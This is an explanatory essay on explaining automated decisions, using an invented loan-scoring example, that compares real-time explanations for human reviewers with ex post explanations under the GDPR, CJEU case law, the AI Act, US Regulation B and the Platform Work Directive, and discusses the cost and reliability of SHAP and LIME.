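# Explaining automated decisions in real time for human review and afterwards for challenge and audit

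## Two moments at which an automated decision is explained

An automated decision is one that a computer system makes about a person or a case, or prepares for a human to approve. Lenders use such systems to score loan applications, tax authorities to pick returns for audit, and online platforms to remove posts. Many of these systems use machine learning, in which an algorithm derives the rules from past cases instead of a person writing them. The resulting model can be accurate even when its own developers can't follow how it reached a given result. *Managing explanations* (2025), a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) paper for financial regulators, defines explainability as the extent to which someone can explain a model's output to a human, and lists deep learning and large language models among the systems that are often hard to explain.

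People ask for an explanation of an automated decision at two different moments. A human reviewer needs one while deciding whether to accept the system's output, and has seconds or minutes to use it. The person affected, a court, a regulator or an auditor may need one long after the decision has taken effect. These later readers may have weeks, but they need an accurate account of a past decision, and an opponent may be looking for flaws in it.

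### A loan example

The lender in this example and all its figures are invented. Its model estimates the probability that an applicant will default, and the lender refers 400 applications a day to four underwriters, the employees who approve or refuse loans. Each underwriter works 450 minutes a day, so the four have 1,800 minutes in total, or 4.5 minutes per application. In that time an underwriter has to open the file, read the application, look at the model's recommendation and accept, change or reject it, a step known as validation. Any explanation of the recommendation has to fit into the same 4.5 minutes.

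One applicant gets an estimated default risk of 31 per cent. The lender's limit is 25 per cent, so the model recommends refusal, and the underwriter agrees. Eleven months later the applicant complains. By then the lender has retrained the model twice on newer loans, and the current version might give her application a different score, or the same score based on different factors. An explanation computed with the current version would not explain the original refusal.

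The underwriter needed a real-time explanation, one that reaches a human reviewer before the output takes effect, in time to influence the decision. The applicant needs an ex post explanation, given after the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) describes contesting a decision as a backward-looking act aimed at getting a past decision revoked and, for simplicity, sets aside cases with a human decision-maker. It notes that where a human has the final say, the person affected must also understand how that human decided in light of the model's recommendation. Because the underwriter reviewed the model's output before the application was refused, the lender has to explain both what the old model did with the old data and how the underwriter then used the result.

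One explanation may not serve both the person reviewing a decision in real time and the person examining it afterwards. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a semi-autonomous car that fails to slow down for a cyclist. The engineers who investigate the crash need a detailed record of every part of the car's decision-making, which would have been no use to the driver. She needed to know only that the car had not recognised the cyclist and that she had to brake, which would be no use to the engineers.

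### Four contexts

*Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) draws finer distinctions, separating four contexts in which people need explanations ("XAI" is short for explainable AI). The lawyer Winston Maxwell and the computer scientist Bruno Dumas wrote the report for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a research body whose members are regulators, companies and universities.

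During design and testing, the data scientists who build the model read the explanations of its decisions. They are experts, and time is not their main constraint. The lender's developers could spend a week finding out why a trial version refuses so many self-employed applicants.

A human in the loop reviews each output before anyone acts on it. The report's examples are a facial recognition match and an alert about possible money laundering. According to the report, the reviewer is likely to have very little time. The explanation should help the reviewer decide what to do. The four underwriters are in this situation.

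A human on the loop watches the system run and can intervene or stop it. This supervisor typically has a dashboard, perhaps a stop button, and again very little time, like a pilot who gets an alert from the autopilot. Maxwell and Dumas would give the supervisor only the critical information needed to confirm that the system is working properly. At the lender, the supervisor might be a manager who sees the refusal rate double in a morning and has to decide whether to suspend the model.

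When a decision is challenged or investigated afterwards, the reader of the explanation is the person affected (such as the refused applicant), a regulator, an auditor or a data scientist who wants to know what happened. There is less time pressure, although the law sets deadlines for some replies.

Maxwell and Dumas admit that the scheme is an oversimplification, and they do not say how long "very little time" is. The length matters because four and a half minutes is enough to read a short chart and think about it, while a supervisor facing an alarm may have time for only one line. The contexts also do not correspond exactly to types of reader. The CERRE report groups regulators, judges and auditors with company staff who handle complaints in its list of audiences. The lender's complaints officer therefore reads an explanation more like an auditor than like an underwriter at the same company.

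*XABPs* (Fettke, Fournier and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on business processes that run with little or no human intervention, similarly classifies explanations by what different readers want, using loans as an example. A loan customer wants to understand the outcome in plain language. The employee who verifies loans wants to know what to do next and why, with updates in real time. An auditor wants to trace what happened through audit trails, logs of the rules applied and reports of exceptions. By contrast, many policy texts call for explainability without specifying whether the explanation should come before or after the decision, or cover the single case or the whole system, according to *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), a paper on public-sector AI.

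### Kinds of explanation

A global explanation describes how a system works as a whole. Maxwell and Dumas compare it to the leaflet in a box of medicine, which lists active ingredients, doses and side effects. It can range from a general overview to the source code and training data, which Beaudouin and colleagues think a high-stakes lawsuit would probably require. The lender's version might read: "The model estimates risk from income, existing debt, time in the current job and payment history, and it is less accurate for people with short credit records."

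A local explanation gives the reasons for one particular output. An applicant who asks "Why was my loan denied?" might be told, "The model put your risk of default at 31 per cent, mainly because of your existing debt." Underwriter and applicant both need this kind of explanation first, since each is dealing with a single case. However, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) point out in *Explaining Explanations in AI* that explaining one decision gives no evidence that the model as a whole deserves trust. An underwriter who knows why the model arrived at 31 per cent still does not know how often it is wrong about similar applicants.

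Feature attribution is a form of local explanation that gives each input a share of the responsibility for the output. Suppose the lender's average applicant has a risk of 12 per cent. For the refused applicant, the attribution might be that existing debt adds 15 percentage points, a short time in her job adds 7, and her income subtracts 3, giving a risk of 31 per cent. An underwriter can absorb that quickly, but the computer may not be able to produce it quickly.

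Such a list can mislead because it gives each input a single weight. Mittelstadt and colleagues identify two problems with this. First, the effect of an input may depend on how much it changes. Paying off a tenth of the debt might barely change the applicant's risk, while paying off half might cut it sharply, and "15 points" shows neither effect. Second, inputs interact. If her debt counts heavily only because her income is modest, there is no obviously correct way to divide the effect between debt and income.

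A counterfactual explanation states what change in the inputs would have changed the output: "With debts of €9,000 instead of €14,000, the model would have recommended approval." The CERRE report notes that such statements generally give the smallest change within the person's control, and that they are valuable because they let people adjust their behaviour. This helps with the next application but is less obviously useful for a complaint about the last one, since showing that a smaller debt would have led to approval does not show that the refusal was wrong.

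An interpretable model is simple enough for its own calculation to serve as the explanation. The usual example is a decision tree, a chain of if-then choices. At the lender, one branch might read "Debt above 40 per cent of income, and less than two years in the job: recommend refusal." This avoids the need for a separate explanation, which could be wrong. But Maxwell and Dumas warn that a demand for explanations can lead developers to choose rule-based models even where machine learning predicts better, although they expect this trade-off to shrink. Size also matters. A tree with thousands of branches explains very little to someone with 4.5 minutes, and Beaudouin and colleagues observe that any AI system, including one built from explicit rules, can grow too complex to understand.

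For models that are not interpretable, developers use post hoc methods, which explain a model from outside after training. Some change the inputs slightly and measure how the output changes. Others fit a simple model around the one decision in question, like a straight line drawn along a short stretch of a curve. Mittelstadt and colleagues stress that these methods aim to show how a model behaved, not how it works internally. The approximation may be good close to the applicant's case and poor a little further away, which harms a reader who does not know where it stops holding. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects what produced the output. An interpretable model's calculation is faithful by construction, but a post hoc explanation has to be checked.

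### "Post hoc" and "ex ante"

Two terms in this literature cause trouble, because writers use them in incompatible senses.

"Post hoc" can refer to a technique, a moment or a scope. Many writers use it for a moment. Fettke and colleagues reserve it for explanations generated after a process has finished, as opposed to "ex-ante" and "run-time" ones. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026), which proposes unified definitions for the field, also distinguishes explanations by whether they come before or after the event they explain. Beaudouin and colleagues give "post hoc" as another name for local explainability, which is a matter of scope.

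The method used to explain a decision and the moment at which the explanation is used can vary independently. The underwriter's list of points for debt, job and income comes from a post hoc method, but she uses it in real time, before she has decided anything. The "post" refers to the training of the model, which ended some time ago. If the lender had instead used a decision tree and kept a copy, it could answer the complaint eleven months later by reading off the branch. That explanation would be ex post but would involve no post hoc method.

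The distinction between post hoc techniques and explanations given after a decision matters because criticism of the techniques can be mistaken for criticism of the timing. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that post hoc explanations cannot support genuine contestation because they have no formal relationship to the reasoning behind the output. This is a serious objection to the methods, though probably too strong, since an imperfect attribution could still lead a loan applicant to notice that the lender had recorded her debt incorrectly. The argument would make no sense as an objection to timing, because people can only challenge a decision after it is made, and any explanation given in response to the challenge comes later still.

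"Ex ante" is more confusing, because writers agree that it refers to a time but disagree about which one. *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017), an article on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), uses it to mean before any automated decision has taken place. An ex ante explanation in this sense can cover only how the system works in general, because the reasons for a particular decision do not exist yet. The article makes an exception for a simple model that the provider has fully disclosed, since a person could in principle work out the result in advance. *Making Things Explainable vs Explaining* (Sovrano, Vitali and Palmirani, 2021) follows the same usage when it describes the GDPR's duties to inform people about automated decision-making as ex ante.

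Maxwell and Dumas, by contrast, use "ex-ante" for the explanation that a human reviewer gets before making a decision. The model has already produced its output by then, so the explanation can be as specific as needed. At the lender, a notice on the website about how the model scores applicants is ex ante in the sense of Wachter and colleagues, and the underwriter's screen is ex ante in the sense of the CERRE report. Anyone who combines the two definitions will wrongly conclude that the underwriter can never learn the reasons for the score. This confusion can be avoided by saying whether an explanation comes before the model runs, before the human decides, or after the decision takes effect.

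In *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, Selbst and Powles reply to Wachter and colleagues that rigid separations between ex ante and ex post, or between system and decision, miss the point. They would judge an explanation by what it enables the person to do, such as contest a decision or recognise that she has a discrimination claim. This reading of the GDPR has much to support it, but timing still matters under their test. An underwriter has to act before the refusal and an applicant after it, and an explanation that arrives too late, or describes the wrong version of the model, helps neither of them.

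Bad explanations also do different damage at the two moments. Before the decision, they can lead the reviewer to accept the model's error. Maxwell and Dumas cite research in which explanations strengthened automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when it is wrong. An underwriter who reviews 100 cases a day can repeat the same mistake many times before anyone notices. After the decision, a bad explanation can misdirect the challenge. An applicant who is told that her debt was decisive may never check the employment dates, which contained the real error. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* argues that in institutions that owe people consistent reasons, explanations that vary arbitrarily between similar cases are worse than none because they give a false impression of transparency.

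| | Real-time explanation | Ex post explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | The underwriter | The applicant, a complaints officer, a court, a regulator or an auditor |
| Time available | Part of 4.5 minutes | Usually days or weeks |
| Question asked | Should I accept this recommendation? | Why did the lender refuse this loan eleven months ago, and was the refusal justified? |
| Cost of a wrong explanation | A wrong approval or refusal, possibly repeated across many cases | A valid complaint fails or never begins, and the error stands |

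## What the law requires at each moment, and how long it allows

The law is much more specific about explanations given after a decision than about those given before it. People in the EU who are refused a loan by a computer can demand an explanation and should normally receive it within a month. A US lender must give its reasons for refusing a loan, or offer to give them, within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The main EU statute lists what the underwriter with 4.5 minutes per case must be able to do, but not how much time she must have to do it.

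### One month from the request

If the refused applicant lives in the EU, Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets her ask the lender whether it made an automated decision about her. If it did, she is entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and likely consequences of the processing. The lender should already have given her a general version of this information when it collected her data.

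Under Article 12(3), the lender must answer without undue delay, and at the latest one month after receiving the request. It can take two more months if the request is complex or if there are many requests, but it must tell her so, and why, within the first month. If her request arrives on 3 March, she should have either the explanation or notice of a delay by 3 April, and the explanation by 3 June at the latest.

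The one-month deadline runs from her request, however old the decision is. She can ask eleven months after the refusal, and the lender then has a month to explain a score from a model it has since retrained twice. Whether it can do so depends on what it stored when it made the decision.

If a lender relies on a contract or on consent to automate a decision, Article 22(3) gives the applicant further rights to have a person at the lender intervene, to express her point of view, and to contest the decision. Article 12(3) covers these requests too, but it only requires the lender to tell her within a month what action it has taken. There is no separate deadline for completing a human review.

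The UK kept the one-month period after leaving the EU. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets an organisation pause this period while it waits for details it reasonably needs to identify what the person is asking for. The Act also requires organisations to acknowledge a data protection complaint within 30 days.

All this helps the applicant only if the refusal was a decision "based solely on automated processing" with legal or similarly significant effects. Her lender will point out that an underwriter looked at the file and agreed with the model.

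### When a score counts as a decision

A German borrower faced a version of that argument when she asked SCHUFA, a private credit information agency, about her data. A bank had refused her a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency told her the score and outlined its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, had to decide whether a score that one company calculates and another uses can itself be an automated decision.

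The German court that referred the case described what would happen if the agency's score did not count as a decision. The agency would have no decision to explain, and the bank could not explain the score because it lacked the information. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier guidance in which EU data protection authorities told lenders that they must be able to explain any score they rely on, which is hard when the score comes from another company.

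In its SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21), the CJEU (2023) applied three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and its effects must be legal or similarly significant. The court found the word "decision" broad enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay. The calculation was clearly automated. On the third condition, the German court had found that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The CJEU concluded that calculating a score is itself an automated decision where the score "plays a determining role" in the granting of credit.

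The lender in the loan example calculates its own scores, so there is no gap between two companies and the judgment does not settle the applicant's case. But the court's reasoning depended on how heavily the final decision relied on the score, a question that also arises within a single company. The court set no threshold percentage. The applicant has a good argument that the model made the decision if the four underwriters accept 99 recommendations in 100, while the lender has the better argument if they overturn one in five after looking at the file.

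### What counts as an adequate explanation

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives a person subject to an automated decision "a genuine right to an explanation", both of how the mechanism worked and of the result it produced in her case. Scholars had argued for years about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation, a phrase that appears only in recital 71, which is part of the introductory text. The ruling settled the main point against Wachter and colleagues, who concluded in 2017 that no binding right existed.

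The case (C-203/22) began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The assessment had treated her as unable to afford the contract, but according to the Vienna court that referred the case, the information she received, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good.

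An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought that she needed at least four things:

- the personal data used for each factor
- the mathematical formula
- the value she received on each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The company was also to supply a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check that the other information was accurate.

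The CJEU instead requires the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because a reader could not be expected to follow either one. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the judgment, mentions that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, though the court does not call it one and does not require it.

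An adequate answer to the refused applicant might name her existing debts and short time in her job as the main reasons for her score, and say how much smaller her debts would have had to be for the model to recommend approval. Both statements must be true of the model that scored her. The words "actually applied" seem to rule out even a clear answer if the lender calculated it with a later version of the model.

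The judgment does not endorse any particular technical method, and standard methods may not be enough. State and colleagues showed legal experts several explanations of a credit decision, including feature attributions and examples of similar applicants who received a different outcome. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, and the researchers could not say that any one method complied with the GDPR. The study was small, with nine questionnaires and six interviews, and it tested the experts' expectations, not what a court would accept.

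Trade secrets no longer justify a flat refusal. A company that considers part of the information protected has to give that part to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to data about other people, such as the list of comparison scores in the Vienna case. National law can't exclude the right as a general rule when a trade secret is at stake, as an Austrian provision did. Under this ruling, SCHUFA would have had to show the factors and weights to the authority and let it decide whether trade secrecy justified withholding them.

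A dispute over an explanation can last years beyond the one-month deadline for providing it. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give the customer adequate information. The CJEU answered the follow-up questions in February 2025, leaving the Vienna court to decide the case. A lender may therefore have to defend an explanation five years after giving it.

### Decisions in which a human took part

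The AI Act, the EU's 2024 statute on artificial intelligence, covers some people whom the GDPR's rules on automated decisions leave out. Under Article 86, a person can ask the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the system played and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies to decisions based on most types of AI system that the Act lists as high-risk, including those that assess individuals' creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

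Article 86 does not contain the word "solely", so the loan applicant could use it even if her underwriter had weighed the case with care. The lender would then have to tell her how the score and the underwriter's judgment each entered into the refusal. But Article 86 sets no deadline, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Oddly, this means the lender has a deadline for explaining a refusal the computer made on its own, but none for explaining a refusal by a human who relied on the same score.

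It is also unclear when people can start relying on Article 86. An amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so its start date arguably did not move. But anyone who relied on it before December 2027 would probably be told that no system counts as high-risk yet.

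French law already goes further when a public body makes the decision. According to the CERRE report, a person can ask how far and in what way an algorithm contributed to an individual decision, which data it processed and where they came from, and what operations it performed. She can also ask for the parameters and their weights as applied to her situation. These rights apply even when an official made the decision and the algorithm only contributed to it. The information they provide is closer to the Vienna expert's list than to the short account the CJEU has in mind, and a citizen without technical training may find it less useful.

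### Deadlines that start before anyone complains

In the EU the lender can usually wait for a request, but in the United States the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation B, require it to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the lender refuses the application, it must either include the specific reasons in the notice or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. It must answer such a request within 30 days, so an applicant who has to ask may not get the reasons until 120 days after the lender received her completed application.

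The reasons must be specific, and they must be the principal ones. A lender can't simply cite its internal standards or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary on Regulation B advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and requires the reasons to describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "existing debt too high in relation to income" and "short time in current job" would be enough, without a counterfactual.

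Regulation B requires less of each explanation than the CJEU does, but it applies to every refusal, whether a person or a program made it, so nobody has to argue about whether the decision was "solely" automated. A lender that refuses 100 applicants a day owes 100 sets of reasons, or 100 offers to provide them. It will find it easier to produce the reasons when it scores each application than to reconstruct them later.

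From 1 January 2027, California's privacy regulations require businesses to give notice before they use technology to replace human decision-making in significant matters, such as jobs and housing. People can then ask how the technology worked in their case, and the business has 45 days to answer, or 90 with an extension. Federal financial-privacy law takes much of a lender's data outside these regulations, so the regulations will probably matter more to employers and landlords than to lenders.

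The shortest deadlines are in the EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states must put into national law by 2 December 2026. It protects people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. If a platform uses an automated system to make or support a decision to suspend a courier's account or withhold her pay, it must give her written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. She can then ask for a review, and the platform must send a substantiated written reply within two weeks of her request. The directive also requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account.

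The deadline for correcting a decision that infringed the courier's rights may be hard to apply. Read literally, the directive requires the platform to correct the decision within two weeks of adopting it. If the platform suspends her on 1 March and she asks for a review on 11 March, its reply is due by 25 March, but the time for correcting the decision runs out on 15 March. National legislators may deal with this when they write the directive into their own law.

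The platform rules require the two kinds of explanation at nearly the same time. A human has to decide on the suspension, and the courier has to have written reasons by the time it takes effect, so the platform will need much of the same material for both explanations on the same day. The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar rule for online posts. A platform that removes a post must give the user its reasons by the date the restriction begins.

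### What the reviewer must be able to do

Article 14 of the AI Act is the main rule on explanations before a decision, although it never uses the word. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and spot malfunctions and unexpected results
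- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly, for example with the interpretation tools available
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely

The deployer in turn has to give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 sets no minimum time for a review and no limit on how long the explanation may take to appear. (The US Food and Drug Administration, by contrast, considers urgency when it decides which clinical software to regulate as a medical device.) Four and a half minutes per loan application is therefore neither lawful nor unlawful in itself. A regulator could still argue from the article's list of abilities that 20 seconds is too short, because an underwriter could press the "reject recommendation" button in that time but could hardly interpret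 the output correctly, so the lender would not have enabled effective oversight. This argument seems sound to me only in extreme cases, because a lender cannot tell from Article 14 whether two minutes would be enough.

Readers also have to infer from the adopted article whether the underwriter must get reasons for the individual score. In the CERRE report, Maxwell and Dumas regretted that the 2021 draft did not mention local explanations, but thought that a reviewer would generally need one to interpret a particular output. The adopted article still refers to interpreting the output without mentioning local explanations, so their point still applies.

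Article 14 is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. The deployer generally may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The article again sets no time limit for this review.

How well the reviewer does her job also affects what the organisation must do afterwards. Under the Californian regulations, a decision counts as human only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. Under the UK's 2025 act, the test is whether there was "meaningful human involvement". If reviewers approve everything unread, the law may treat the organisation's decisions as automated.

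### The passenger who could not be told why

The judgment that deals most directly with both moments concerns air travel. Under an EU directive, airlines send booking data to a national passenger information unit 24 to 48 hours before departure and again once boarding has closed. The unit checks the data against preset criteria and databases of wanted persons to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. An officer must review every match individually before the unit can pass it to the police or another authority.

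The directive requires the unit to use "pre-determined" criteria. In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, 2022), the CJEU held that this excludes self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or their weights, without human intervention or review.

It then gave opacity as a second reason, because with such technology it might be impossible to understand why the program had picked out a passenger. The officer has to decide whether the match gives grounds for reasonable suspicion, and she has little to assess if she doesn't know the reason for it. Without that reason, a passenger who later goes to court may also be unable to show that the result was discriminatory, and so may lose her right to an effective remedy under Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.

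The CJEU also held that, because the system produces a fairly substantial number of false matches, officers must have clear and objective criteria for checking whether a match really concerns someone who may be involved in serious crime and whether the processing was discriminatory. Where the officer and the software disagree, the authorities must prefer the officer's conclusion.

The passenger is entitled to more information once her case reaches court. At the administrative stage, she must be able to understand enough about how the criteria and programs work to decide whether to go to court, but she need not see the criteria themselves. In court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs apply them. The passenger must be able to examine them too, unless state security is under threat.

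Maxwell and Dumas draw very broad conclusions from this case and an earlier one on surveillance. In the CERRE report, they write that the court wants machine learning prohibited in systems that detect terrorism. They also conclude that a local explanation for the human reviewer is a fundamental right whenever a decision seriously affects someone's rights and freedoms. In their view, the person affected has a similar right whenever she would otherwise lose an effective remedy.

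The first conclusion goes beyond what the court wrote. The ban covers systems "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process". A model that engineers train once, check and then freeze does not obviously fit that description. An essay on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog (2023) calls the passage ambiguous and reads it as allowing machine learning to help set the criteria under very strict conditions. The opacity argument favours Maxwell and Dumas on frozen neural networks, which can be as hard to understand as those still learning, but it gives no reason to exclude a frozen decision tree that an officer can read.

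The second conclusion is partly right. The part about the passenger rests on the Charter's right to an effective remedy, which applies beyond airports, and the court drew on earlier cases about other subjects to decide what she must be told. The part about the officer has much less support, because the court worked out what the officer needs from a directive that expressly orders an individual review of every match. The court did not declare that human reviewers in general must receive explanations, so an underwriter at a private lender could not get one by citing this judgment. The underwriter would have to rely on Article 14 of the AI Act, which applies from December 2027.

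### Who may ask, what they must receive and by when

| Rule | Who may ask or must be told | What they must receive | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 12(3) and 15(1)(h) | A person subject to a solely automated decision with significant effects | A concise, intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data | One month from the request, or three if the lender extends the period |
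| GDPR, Article 22(3) | The same person, where the decision rests on a contract or consent | Human intervention and a chance to give her view and contest the decision | News of the action taken within the same period; no date for finishing the review |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A person adversely affected by a decision based on a listed high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No deadline |
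| Regulation B (US) | Anyone refused credit | The specific principal reasons | 30 days from the completed application, or 30 days from a request made within 60 days of the notice |
| California privacy regulations | A person subject to a significant decision made without real human involvement | An account of how the technology worked in her case | 45 days from the request, or 90 if extended; from 1 January 2027 |
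| Platform Work Directive, reasons | A worker whose account is suspended or whose pay is withheld, among others | Written reasons | The day the decision takes effect |
| Platform Work Directive, review | The same worker | A substantiated written reply | Two weeks from the request |
| Passenger data directive, as the CJEU reads it | The passenger | First an understanding of how the criteria and programs work, then all the grounds and evidence | The first before she decides whether to sue, the second during the court case |
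| Passenger data directive, as the CJEU reads it | The reviewing officer | Objective criteria for checking the match | Before the unit passes the match on; no review time set |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The person overseeing a high-risk system | The means to understand, interpret, override and stop it | While the system is in use; no review time set; from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

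## Computing an explanation before the reviewer must decide

Article 14 of the AI Act sets no time for a review, so the lender's staffing determines how long an explanation can take. Its underwriters have 270 seconds per application. Some of that time passes while the model scores the case, software computes the explanation, the screen displays it, and the underwriter reads it.

Suppose the underwriter needs 220 seconds to read the application and record a decision, which leaves 50 seconds for the explanation. At four words a second, she needs 25 of those to read 100 words. Scoring and display typically take a fraction of a second, so software that starts only when she opens the file has about 25 seconds to compute the explanation. A 20-second computation would fit, but waiting for it on each of 100 cases would take 33 minutes of her day.

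The lender can avoid this wait by computing explanations while applications are still in the queue. A bank that checks card payments has no queue, because its system must approve or block each payment while the customer is at the till. *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (2017) puts the acceptable delay for a prediction on the order of milliseconds. A slow fraud model holds up the customer, a problem that *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) describes as often overlooked.

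A system can meet such a limit by explaining very few payments. *A Dual-Path Generative Framework for Zero-Day Fraud Detection in Banking Systems* (2026) describes a design with a 50-millisecond limit that computes a feature attribution only when a payment's anomaly score exceeds a threshold. An expert then reviews that payment. The bank has no stored explanation for any other payment, so if a customer later asks why it let a fraudulent one through, the bank has to compute the explanation then.

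### What an exact attribution costs

The attribution in that design is a SHAP value, short for "Shapley additive explanation". Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the idea from a rule in game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features, meaning the model's inputs, and the winnings are the gap between this applicant's risk and the average risk. The share of feature *i* is its Shapley value:

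$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

*F* is the set of all *M* features, *S* is any subset of *F* that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of features in *S*. *v*(*S*) is the model's average output given only the features in *S*. The square bracket is the change in that output when feature *i* is added to *S*. The fraction in front weights each change so that the total is the average change over every order in which the features can be added.

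The attribution for the refused applicant gave her debt 15 points. If the lender's model used only debt, time in the job and income, the calculation for debt might look like this:

| Features already known | Risk without debt | Risk with debt | Change in points | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 24% | 12 | 1/3 |
| Time in job | 16% | 34% | 18 | 1/6 |
| Income | 9% | 21% | 12 | 1/6 |
| Time in job and income | 13% | 31% | 18 | 1/3 |

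The weighted average of the changes is 15. Her debt adds six more points when the model also has the information that she started her job recently, and the Shapley value splits those six points equally between debt and time in the job. Other splits are possible, but Lundberg and Lee show that only Shapley values satisfy all three of these conditions: the shares add up to the output, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

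Three features have eight subsets, counting the empty one and the full one. Each additional feature doubles the number, so *M* features have 2^*M* subsets, and an exact calculation needs the value of *v* for each. Most models can't run with inputs missing, so the software fills the gaps with values from background rows, which are records of other applicants, and averages the model's outputs.

With 100 background rows and 10 microseconds per run of the model, the times on a single processor are:

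- 12 features: 4,096 subsets and 409,600 runs, or about 4 seconds
- 20 features: 1,048,576 subsets and about 105 million runs, or about 17 minutes
- 30 features: about 1.1 billion subsets and 107 billion runs, or about 12 days

Spreading the work across more processors shortens these times, but ten extra features multiply them by about a thousand. Using fewer background rows also saves time but makes the average less reliable. The choice of rows can change the explanation too. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection*, Psychoula, Gutmann and colleagues (2021) explained the same card transaction using first normal and then fraudulent transactions as the background. The explanations stayed fairly consistent for logistic regression and a single decision tree, but varied more for neural networks and for models that combine many trees. An underwriter who reads "debt adds 15 points"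 should therefore know which applicants the lender used for comparison.

### Sampling a few thousand cases

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same paper, estimates Shapley values from a sample of the subsets. It runs the model on each sampled subset and fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs. It weights the subsets so that the regression coefficients approach the Shapley values as the sample grows. The smallest and largest subsets get the most weight. With 2,000 subsets, the 20-feature example takes 2 seconds instead of 17 minutes.

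A sample of that size may be adequate for a loan model. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) found in *FastSHAP* that KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model evaluations to match the accuracy of their own faster method on three datasets with 12 to 96 features. Greater precision takes more time. In tests of *PolySHAP* (2026), an extension of KernelSHAP, run time rose in proportion to the number of evaluations.

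KernelSHAP does much worse when there are many features. *QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 1,000 samples on text classifiers with 5,000 features. It took 3 to 20 seconds per text, and its median error was between 10 and 43 per cent of the largest attribution, depending on the dataset. This was a severe test because there were five features for every sample, and KernelSHAP should do far better on a 20-feature loan model. But the underwriter can't see the error on her screen. If the true contributions of two features are close, a second run on the same application may list them in a different order.

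LIME, an older method, samples variations of the case itself. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure:

1. Create many altered copies of the case.
2. Run the model on each copy.
3. Give more weight to copies that resemble the original.
4. Fit a simple linear model with only a few features to the results, and show its coefficients as the explanation.

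Explaining one prediction from a model made up of 1,000 decision trees took under 3 seconds on a laptop, with 5,000 samples. Explaining one from a large image-recognition network took about 10 minutes, because each run of the network was much slower. Current hardware would be faster than in 2016, when these timings were reported, but the time still depends on the number of samples and the speed of the model.

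LIME's main weakness is that a straight line may fit the model badly even close to the applicant's case. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a highly non-linear model may have no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the line fits the sampled copies and showing the user the result, which would give an underwriter a reason to ignore a poor explanation. They also consider the method fairly robust to sampling noise. By contrast, *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the random sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

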